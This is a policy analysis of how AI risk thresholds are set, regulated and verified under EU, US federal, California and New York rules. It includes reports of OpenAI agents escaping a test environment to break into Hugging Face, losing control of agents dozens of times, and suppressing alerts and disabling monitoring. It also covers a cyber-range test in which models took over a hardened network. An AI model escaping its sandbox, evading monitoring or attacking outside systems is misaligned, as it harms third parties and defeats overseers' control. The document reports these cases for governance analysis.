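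These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment published in July, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Cooley gives 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans therefore has no duty to monitor it under these rules yet, although other laws still apply.

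Some rules already bind deployers and don't depend on a developer's threshold. The Act's original bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. From 2 December 2026, the July amendment also bars deployers from using AI to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Since August, deployers have had to tell people about deepfakes, some AI-generated publications on matters of public interest, and the use of emotion recognition, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* describes.

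The duty to follow instructions could change that. If the instructions require a certain filter to stay on, a deployer that switches it off after December 2027 would probably break the law as well as its contract. Deployers often dismiss these duties as "the vendor's job", according to an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

US federal agencies must manage the risks of "high-impact" AI under the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using it, an agency must test it and assess its impact. If the agency can't access the model, it must test from outside, for example by sending questions and examining the answers. A reviewer who wasn't involved in the development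 checks the assessment, and a named person signs to accept the risk. The agency then has to monitor the system and, where appropriate, let people appeal against decisions made using it. If the agency can't comply, it must stop using the AI unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

This makes it much easier to find out who approved a system, but the memo doesn't limit how much risk that person may accept. It also doesn't cover AI that is part of national security systems.

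Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop contacted 28 of them and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on its risk practices for 90 high-impact uses, including help with reading breast exams, and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. Several departments had published no update, including Homeland Security, whose agents use a face-recognition app called Mobile Fortify to identify people.

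The Environmental Protection Agency moved a records system out of the high-impact category, and the Department of Energy did the same with two Microsoft Copilot tools. These changes may have been correct, since an office assistant is seldom the main basis for a decision about somebody's rights. But agencies have the same incentive as developers to stay below a threshold that brings extra work, and they also classify their own systems.

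In August the government's personnel office went further, saying that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). But the rules require agencies to publish a summary and justification when they decide that a use in a category presumed to be high-impact is not high-impact, so outsiders should at least be able to see the reasoning.

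### When the setting changes

Suppose a developer releases a model with dangerous cyber capabilities because its filters block most attacks. A deployer turns the filters off for its security team, and an employee uses the model to break into a competitor. The developer can say that its risk assessment assumed the filters were on. The deployer can say that the developer approved the model for release and never mentioned that condition. Both may be right if neither the contract nor the instructions cover the filters.

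The closest documented case involves the Pentagon, though nobody has linked it to any harm. According to Tom's Hardware, the Pentagon demanded in February 2026 that Anthropic drop restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused. OpenAI then reached an agreement that permits all lawful purposes. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that other developers had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI named no companies and stood to benefit from the comparison. But if it was right, an assessment that assumed the usual safeguards would not have applied to those deployments.

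OpenAI addressed this by keeping control of the safeguards. It provides the model only through the cloud, runs and updates the filters itself, and keeps staff with security clearance involved. It can also end the contract if the department breaks the terms. This closes much of the gap because the customer can't quietly remove a filter. But few other people can check how well the arrangement works, because the model runs in classified systems.

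A risk rating can also fail to apply to a deployment when nobody has deliberately removed a safeguard. In its February risk assessment, for example, Anthropic overlooked the contractors' platforms where its own biological-weapons filters were off. An outside deployer is even less likely to know which settings a developer assumed.

European law will settle some of these disputes. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new, high-risk purpose. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it clearly said that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A bank that turned a chatbot with that restriction into a loan assessor would become responsible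 for it without a right to the original provider's help. The amendment postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 25.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who is responsible when a company modifies a general-purpose model too little to create a new one. Possibly nobody would have to update the documentation, even if the change weakened a safeguard. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on dividing responsibility between suppliers and users of high-risk systems, according to the think tank CERRE (2026).

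The gap is widest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can write conditions into the licence, but it can't see who has trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and filters on its own servers don't apply to copies running elsewhere. A deployer therefore needs to know how dangerous the model is without safeguards.

An organisation that deploys a free and open-source model may have to find out for itself what the developer's documentation would otherwise tell it. The EU AI Act exempts developers of these models from the documentation duties in Article 53 unless the model has systemic risk. The US purchasing memo doesn't require agencies to apply its rules to models they get under a free, open-source licence, though it tells them to do their own checks before use.

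A deployer that runs its own copy of a model gets better evidence, because it can test the model as thoroughly as it likes and keep the same version for years. The bank's 300,000 payments would still count as evidence after the developer's next update. But the bank would itself have to run the filters and monitoring that OpenAI provides for Astra, and it could not blame the developer if it left one out.

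## What can regulators do with thresholds that companies write themselves?

Regulators can turn a company's safety framework into a legal duty without deciding how much risk is acceptable. California, New York and the European Union have done this by requiring the largest developers to set thresholds for severe risks while letting each developer choose its own levels. A regulator can then punish a company for breaking its commitments, but this is only useful if those commitments are specific.

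### Four legal uses of a threshold

The Frontier Model Forum argues that thresholds help outside oversight by giving overseers a concrete standard. The law uses thresholds in four ways, and only some of them give a regulator a standard it can apply.

| Use | What the threshold decides | Laws and proposals | Who sets the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which developers have duties | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue in California and New York, 10²⁵ operations in the EU | Legislature |
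| Reporting | When a developer must tell the state about an incident | "Critical safety incidents" in California and New York, "serious incidents" in the EU | Legislature |
| Acceptance | Whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead | Company frameworks in California and New York, risk tiers in the EU code | The company |
| Stopping | When the state may block, suspend or withdraw a model | The EU AI Act, and federal proposals in the United States | The state |

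California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. Most of the demanding duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

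The EU's compute threshold is one-tenth of the one in the two American laws, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's rules for systemic risk but not under either of those laws. The Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold as posing systemic risk if it is just as capable as models above it, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

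Neither American law covers deployers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models don't count as frontier developers. A bank that switched off a model's filters would be accountable for it only under other laws, if at all.

The revenue test also exempts some developers of very large models from fines. A developer of such a model with $400 million in revenue must still report critical incidents and publish basic information about the model. But the main penalties in both laws apply only to large developers, and this company's revenue is too low for it to count as one.

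### What California makes a company write down

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework describing its approach to ten topics. These include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks from using its models internally.

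The law lets each company decide how high to set its threshold. It defines how large an event must be to count as a catastrophe but sets no maximum likelihood. A developer could comply whether it accepts a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an event each year.

Under the law, a developer can disregard information that people could easily find elsewhere, but other AI models don't count toward that baseline. A company therefore can't excuse a model's advice on weapons by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same advice.

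When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and explain how far outsiders took part. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries sent to the office and all incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office will publish only anonymised, combined information about incidents. This secrecy protects security details but makes it hard for the public to see whether officials act on what companies tell them.

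A large developer that breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident or misleads people about its compliance faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue to collect. That maximum is less than a day's revenue even for the smallest companies the law counts as large developers, since $500 million a year is about $1.4 million a day. The law also protects employees who assess these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, who might not otherwise learn of it.

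### Why the Hugging Face attack did not count

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, results in actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
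- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face. California said the attack did not meet its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody is known to have died or been injured, which rules out most of the categories of reportable incident. The deception category comes closer, since OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill and not their honesty. But a regulator would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

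Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the narrow law is a mistake and that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed its predecessor, SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that critics called this technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The final version of SB 53 also dropped the Attorney General's power to make rules, so the state can't widen the list of incidents without new legislation.

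OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

This would have covered the July attack but not every serious warning. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Such a case need not involve another organisation's data, so OpenAI's definition could miss it. SB 53's existing category for deception might cover it, but only if the state could show the link to catastrophe.

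### What New York adds

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies SB 53's list of incidents, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably not count under it either. But a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has happened, so it can't delay the report by prolonging its own investigation.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* also requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles the ten topics. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules to carry out the act, including extra reporting requirements. The office could probably use this power to ask for reports of near misses. California's closest equivalent is an annual review by its Department of Technology, which can only recommend changes to the definitions of who is covered.

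New York can impose fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the office's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the office can't refuse a filing because a model is too risky. The statement covers ownership and contact details, not the model's risks, and the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

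### The EU's risk tiers

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but gives little detail on how. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* provides that detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security as independent experts appointed by the Commission. The code is voluntary, as its chairs explain in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but a developer that doesn't sign it must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

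A company that follows the code must define risk tiers based on what a model can do. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the tiers must be measurable, and the company must set them before it assesses the model. It may release the model only if all systemic risks are at acceptable levels.

The company still decides what is acceptable. But it can't relax the limit in the week before a launch without departing from the code, and the Commission can compare the result with what the company wrote earlier. In California, a company must describe its thresholds, but they need not be measurable.

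The penalties are also much larger than California's. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, that is up to $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. Under the AI Act the Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses.

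### One company's answer to two regimes

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 serves as the framework that California's SB 53 requires and, in Europe, as the public summary of a separate safety and security framework. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

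The document sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, though most of the loss-of-control tiers are exploratory. A model reaches Tier 2 for weapons if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. The fixed date is useful because if OpenAI compared each model with the one before it, many small increases could add up to a large one without any model reaching the tier.

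But the tiers don't determine what OpenAI must do. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk is above "acceptable levels" unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough, but it never defines those levels. It doesn't assign particular safeguards to a tier or say that any tier is too dangerous for release. It says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of its four risks, but the document doesn't include the estimates. OpenAI says only that it "may" consult outside experts.

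OpenAI makes its firmest promise, to halt at the Critical level, in its Preparedness Framework, but it names a separate document, the governance framework, as its framework under SB 53. To fine OpenAI for breaking that promise, a regulator would first have to show that the promise was part of the framework that is enforceable under the law. OpenAI could reply that the Preparedness Framework describes its own approach, which sometimes goes beyond what the law requires.

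The EU's requirements may be harder to satisfy with general language. Tier 3, the highest tier in OpenAI's document, has almost the same definition for cyberattacks as the Critical level, which Astra reached in September. Samwald and colleagues require at least one tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI now needs a higher tier if it has not added one since May. OpenAI must also record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail, which gives the Commission specific assumptions to check.

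### Why the law can reward vague promises

Suppose two developers publish frameworks in California. The first promises to release a model only if fewer than 1% of attempts to jailbreak it succeed. The second promises "safeguards appropriate to the risk". In tests, 2% of jailbreak attempts succeed against the first company's model and 20% against the second's. The first company has broken its framework and could face a fine of up to $1 million. Jailbreaks work ten times as often on the second company's model, but the Attorney General would have to prove that its safeguards were not "appropriate".

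A lawyer reviewing the first company's framework would probably advise it to remove the number. Companies also have an incentive to set lax thresholds, since they are less likely to break them than strict ones. A law that can punish only broken promises therefore makes it riskier for a company to make careful ones.

The first public allegation under SB 53 concerned this kind of wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging work once OpenAI treated it as High, and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without them.

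Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The company said it needed the extra safeguards only for models that combined high cyber ability with the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI may have meant this from the start, but a company that writes an unclear rule can defend itself with its own interpretation, which a regulator then has to show is unreasonable. California doesn't appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 so far.

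A company can't leave out the difficult subjects, because the law lists ten topics it must cover. New York can go further by making rules that define "in detail". It could, for example, require each company to publish a pass mark for its safeguards, even if the company chose the figure.

Publication also lets people compare frameworks, and SaferAI marked companies down for vague wording. A low score carries no fine, but customers, investors and legislators can use it to press companies to improve. The companies' low scores suggest that this pressure had achieved little by December 2025, although SB 53 had not taken effect when the researchers did their work.

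The EU's tiers deal with the problem more directly because a company that follows the code can't use a purely general standard. The company could still set its limit at a very high tier, and a regulator would then need grounds to call that choice unreasonable.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, and lawmakers can use what the companies disclose to inform later laws. On this view, a vague framework is a poor standard but still gives lawmakers useful information about what a company is willing to promise.

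The Carnegie report treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main decisions California still has to make. It also concludes that the state must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. These are large gaps in a law that depends on verification. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports but has no express power to test a model or inspect a company's records.

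### California sues without using a threshold

The largest enforcement case so far relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim depends on whether a model crossed a capability threshold.

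The state says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also mentions an earlier break-in, in June, at an Australian government portal for health statistics.

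OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company denies obstructing the investigation and says it has not found another incident as severe as the July attack.

Bonta wants a court to order better monitoring and secure test environments, and to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices in question, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) and the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also seeks $2,500 per violation, so the total will depend on how the court counts violations. The penalty would be $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, or $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users.

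A nuisance suit partly solves the problem of vague promises, because the court judges the danger to the public rather than whether the company followed its own rules. A company therefore can't escape the claim by publishing a weak framework. SB 53 doesn't block such suits, since it states that its duties add to those under other laws.

Published thresholds could still matter as evidence. If a company has rated a model as able to carry out serious cyberattacks, it will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen one. The Forum's brief doesn't discuss this form of accountability. But it also gives companies a reason to say less, especially since California calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) notes that OpenAI itself had called the attack a "warning shot".

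Other authorities have moved more slowly. In August a group of state attorneys general warned OpenAI in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that its failure to ensure safety posed an "imminent risk of substantial harm". Myrow reports that 15 other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records and that the Federal Trade Commission has begun investigating the whole industry. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the California suit could produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand evidence from the other. If OpenAI settles first, much of that evidence may never become public.

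### Federal proposals to stop a model

None of the American state laws allows officials to block a model because it is too dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to create that power. In June, he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that transparency laws had suited a time when the risks were unclear, but that the risks had since become real. Under his proposal, which compares AI models to aircraft, developers would have to test their models and have them audited, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that did not meet high safety standards.

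In November Amodei outlined five principles for federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has long supported mandatory risk assessments for commercially released models. SB 53 already requires large developers to summarise such assessments. But one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack had not been released, so a duty to assess risks that began only at release would come too late for that kind of accident.

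A risk assessment also doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable. An aviation regulator can ground an aircraft because it has a standard for safe flight. If an AI regulator had only each developer's own standard, it could halt sales of a strict developer's model while a lax developer kept selling a more dangerous one.

A draft federal bill linked to Anthropic does set numerical limits for an emergency suspension, at 50 casualties and $1 billion, much like the figures in SB 53. Critics consider these triggers too narrow, and the Hugging Face attack helps to explain why. An AI agent breaking into a hospital network without happening to harm anyone would be an alarming sign, but it would fall far below either limit.

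Officials could act earlier if they were allowed to rely on expected harm, but they would then need to know how likely the harm must be, as well as how many casualties it must involve. Officials could also use a broader trigger to punish a company for political reasons, or could shut down a service that hospitals rely on.

*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls even Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate", which would make it a poor basis for a national limit. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei, however, that states should be free to go beyond federal law and that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from being sued for harm. Otherwise, a weak federal threshold could protect people less than having no threshold, because companies would use it as a defence.

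### Acting without an agreed standard

Even without an agreed threshold, the US government has already restricted access to AI models. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, for wider use. Three days later, the government cited national security and issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign access to both, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

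The government didn't have to prove that either model had crossed a published risk limit, and it could act within days, which is valuable if the danger is real. But export controls mainly restrict who gets a technology, and a model too dangerous to export may also be dangerous in the hands of a criminal in the United States. Without a common standard, outsiders also can't tell whether the government treats competing companies alike, and developers can't know in advance which safeguards would be enough.

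The AI researcher Joshua Achiam has argued, with some justification, that the safety field failed to supply such a standard. Researchers and companies spent years on capability thresholds without agreeing on an acceptable likelihood of catastrophe, so officials who needed a limit in 2026 had no agreed one to adopt.

Experts did provide methods for setting a risk limit and deriving capability thresholds from it. Companies could have adopted these methods, and governments could have funded the testing needed to improve them. Experts also can't settle alone whether the public should accept a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster. Even if they had published a figure, a government would still have needed a reason to impose it on everyone else.

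### Who may set the level

Companies know their own models best. Amodei acknowledges the long-standing argument that regulators often know too little to make good economic decisions, so their rules can be burdensome and ineffective. This is a good reason to let developers propose tests and safeguards, but a much weaker reason to let them choose how much risk other people must bear, since a developer keeps much of the profit from a release and would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe.

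Koessler and colleagues would prefer a regulator, which can hire experts, hear from the people affected and revise a threshold without waiting for a new law. But a regulator can also become too close to the industry. New York's office will get its operating budget from the companies it oversees, and in a small field people move easily between regulators and companies. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

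A legislature has the strongest claim to make the basic choice, because voters can remove its members. But legislatures are slow, and few legislators could say which hacking test corresponds to a given risk of disaster. They can leave such details to regulators. Britain's Parliament set only the principle behind ALARP (keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable"), and nuclear regulators later worked with specific figures.

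AI law could divide the work in a similar way. A legislature would set the maximum acceptable yearly likelihood of a catastrophe of a given size. A regulator would translate that limit into capability thresholds and update them as models and safeguards changed. Developers would have to show that they complied with those thresholds, and they could set stricter ones. California has already chosen the size of the catastrophe, so its legislature would mainly need to set the maximum likelihood and give an agency the power to apply that limit.

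Even then, Californians would be choosing a level of risk for people in Brazil or Kenya who can't vote in California. The 27 countries that agreed in Seoul to develop shared thresholds could give some of those people a say through their own governments. Until those countries settle on a figure, the developers' own limits will apply in most of the world.

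## Can outsiders tell whether a threshold has been crossed?

Whoever sets a threshold, somebody outside the company has to be able to check whether a model has crossed it. That takes four things:

- a standard clear enough for a model to fail it
- access to the model and to the company's records of its tests and safeguards
- a sound argument connecting the test results to the danger
- freedom to publish an unwelcome answer

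Outsiders seldom have all four. A tester who is not allowed to publish can report findings only to the company. A critic who can publish but has access only to the released model will mostly measure how often it refuses requests.

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), experts rated 98 statements, and the call for outside verification got the highest average rating. The researchers invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. About 70% of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers from outside it.

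| Statement | Average rating, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold | 1.44 |
| Accredited third parties should check for crossings | 1.28 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
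| State bodies should check for crossings | 0.89 |
| AI companies should check for crossings | 0.79 |
| Crossing a risk threshold should strictly rule out release | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Survey participants from private companies were less keen than the others on telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33). Only 116 people finished the survey, and Schuett and colleagues warn that its questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable, because participants were not asked whether thresholds are the right tool. They also note that it is unclear what information outsiders would need to verify that a model has crossed a threshold.

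### Who can see what

Different outsiders get very different information. A company's board, or a trust that oversees it, is only partly an outsider and can see documents that the public can't.

| Who | What they can examine | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards off | Publish results and warn the public | Depends on voluntary access and can't stop a release |
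| Paid auditor or evaluator | Whatever the contract covers | Test the model or check procedures | Has a reason to keep the client happy |
| Embedded evaluator | Training and safety work as it happens | Check commitments and report incidents | Works there at the company's invitation |
| Board or trust | Full reports and internal criticism | Question executives and sometimes withhold approval | Relies on executives for its information |
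| Member of the public | Published reports and the released model | Criticise, complain to a regulator or stop buying | Can't repeat the most important tests |

The government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), get their access through agreements that OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes as voluntary.

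Outsiders also need time, because a first look can miss a serious risk. In July 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer for its user. CAISI's staff first thought attackers could not exploit the flaws. After more analysis, they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time.

### The UK test of Astra

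On 1 December 2026 the British institute AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It had tested whether the two OpenAI models could break into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. AISI had planted a weak route into its earlier networks for models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the models started with a network connection and no login details, and had to take administrative control of the company's research systems.

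GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, failed every time.

AISI could say the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical for cybersecurity because OpenAI had published a definition of that level. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test matches one of the two ways a model can qualify, which is to carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Each part of that criterion can be compared with what happened in the test.

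| Part of the definition | Evidence from the test | Room for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Only a high-level goal | The models received the objective and nothing else | Very little |
| A new strategy | The models ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks | OpenAI sets no test for what is new |
| A hardened target | The network had separate domains, endpoint protection and a dedicated workstation for administrators | Nobody was defending it, one set of Windows protections was off, and its security updates dated from before September |
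| End to end | The models went from no login details to control of the research systems | A router error let them reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones |

The last row is the weakest match. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur), AISI's researchers concede that the models began "from a position of assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. A strict reader could therefore say that the models carried out most of an attack, but not all of it. The result still strongly supports the rating, especially alongside OpenAI's own trials, in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser.

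A published level also lets outsiders dispute a developer's rating. If OpenAI had rated Astra as High, the same 23 successes would have been public evidence that the rating was too low. AISI could still have reported an alarming result if OpenAI had promised only to release its models "responsibly", but it could not have said whether OpenAI had classified the model correctly.

Without a stated pass mark, test scores are much less useful for telling whether a model has crossed a threshold. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes tests it carried out with OpenAI. On one set of 226 challenges, Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. This is a large improvement, but the totals alone don't show whether either model is Critical, because OpenAI's definition doesn't mention a percentage of challenges.

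It is also easier to confirm that a model has crossed a capability threshold than to show that it hasn't. A success proves that the ability exists, at least under the test's conditions, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave up too soon. AISI acknowledged that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts, so Sol's failures are consistent with OpenAI's High rating but don't prove it.

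### What the test could not settle

AISI confirmed a rating that OpenAI had already announced. OpenAI had good reason to welcome that agreement, so the case doesn't show what would happen if AISI contradicted a company that wanted to release a model.

Outsiders could not have cited AISI's findings to argue against the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI launched the model about two weeks before AISI published them. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested a version of the model from 10 to 13 November, before its release. OpenAI may well have used the findings, since it told The Guardian that it launched with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cybersecurity help.

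The test also covered only OpenAI's rating, not its judgement that the safeguards were good enough. AISI ran the test with the cyber safeguards off, so the result doesn't show how well the public version's safeguards work. To judge them, an outsider would need to attack the model with its safeguards on and compare the result with a pass mark, which OpenAI did not give in its September posts about the release.

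### From hacking skill to the risk of harm

A risk threshold depends on how likely harm is, and Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), was careful not to infer that likelihood from the test. The NCSC reviewed Zero Energy's design. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team.

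A criminal who wanted to use Astra against a real company would have to get past OpenAI's safeguards, gain a foothold in the network, take it over, and avoid the defenders or act faster than they do. AISI's test provides strong evidence about the takeover but very little about the other steps. If the true success rate for the takeover were below 78%, 12 successes in a row would happen at most about 5% of the time, so 78% is a reasonable lower bound. Suppose experts can say only that each of the other steps has between a 5% and 50% chance of success.

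| Step | Chance of success | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Get past the safeguards | 5% to 50% | Assumed |
| Gain a foothold | 5% to 50% | Assumed |
| Take over the network when nobody is watching | 78% to 100% | 12 successes in 12 runs |
| Avoid or outrun the defenders | 5% to 50% | Assumed |
| All four steps | About 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 8 | Multiplication |

The top of the final range is more than a thousand times the bottom. Even if AISI ran the test another thousand times and the model succeeded every time, the range would only shrink to between 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 8. Better evidence about safeguards or defenders would narrow it far more.

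The chance of a success in a given year also depends on the number of attempts. At 1 in 10,000 per attempt, a thousand independent attempts would give about a 10% chance of at least one success. But attempts are not independent, because criminals copy whatever works. Once somebody publishes a reliable jailbreak, the first step could become easy for everyone until OpenAI blocks it. Attackers also choose the weakest targets, so an estimate based on a typical company would be too low.

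Past records are of little help in judging the risk of rare disasters. By the arithmetic the bank used for its payments, it would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show that a yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000. Models also change too fast for old evidence to stay useful. Help Net Security reports that Haigh, based on AISI's work, expects openly downloadable models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Users of those models won't have to get past OpenAI's safeguards.

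The information needed for a better estimate is spread across several organisations. OpenAI knows what people ask its models to do and which requests its filters block. Intelligence agencies may know which criminal groups are planning attacks, and companies know about break-ins they have never made public. The NCSC can combine some of this information. Haigh thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could by themselves compromise some share of British company networks, given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds. OpenAI could hardly have made that judgement from its own tests. But "some share" could mean 2% of networks or 40%, and judging whether a risk threshold has been crossed would require knowing which.

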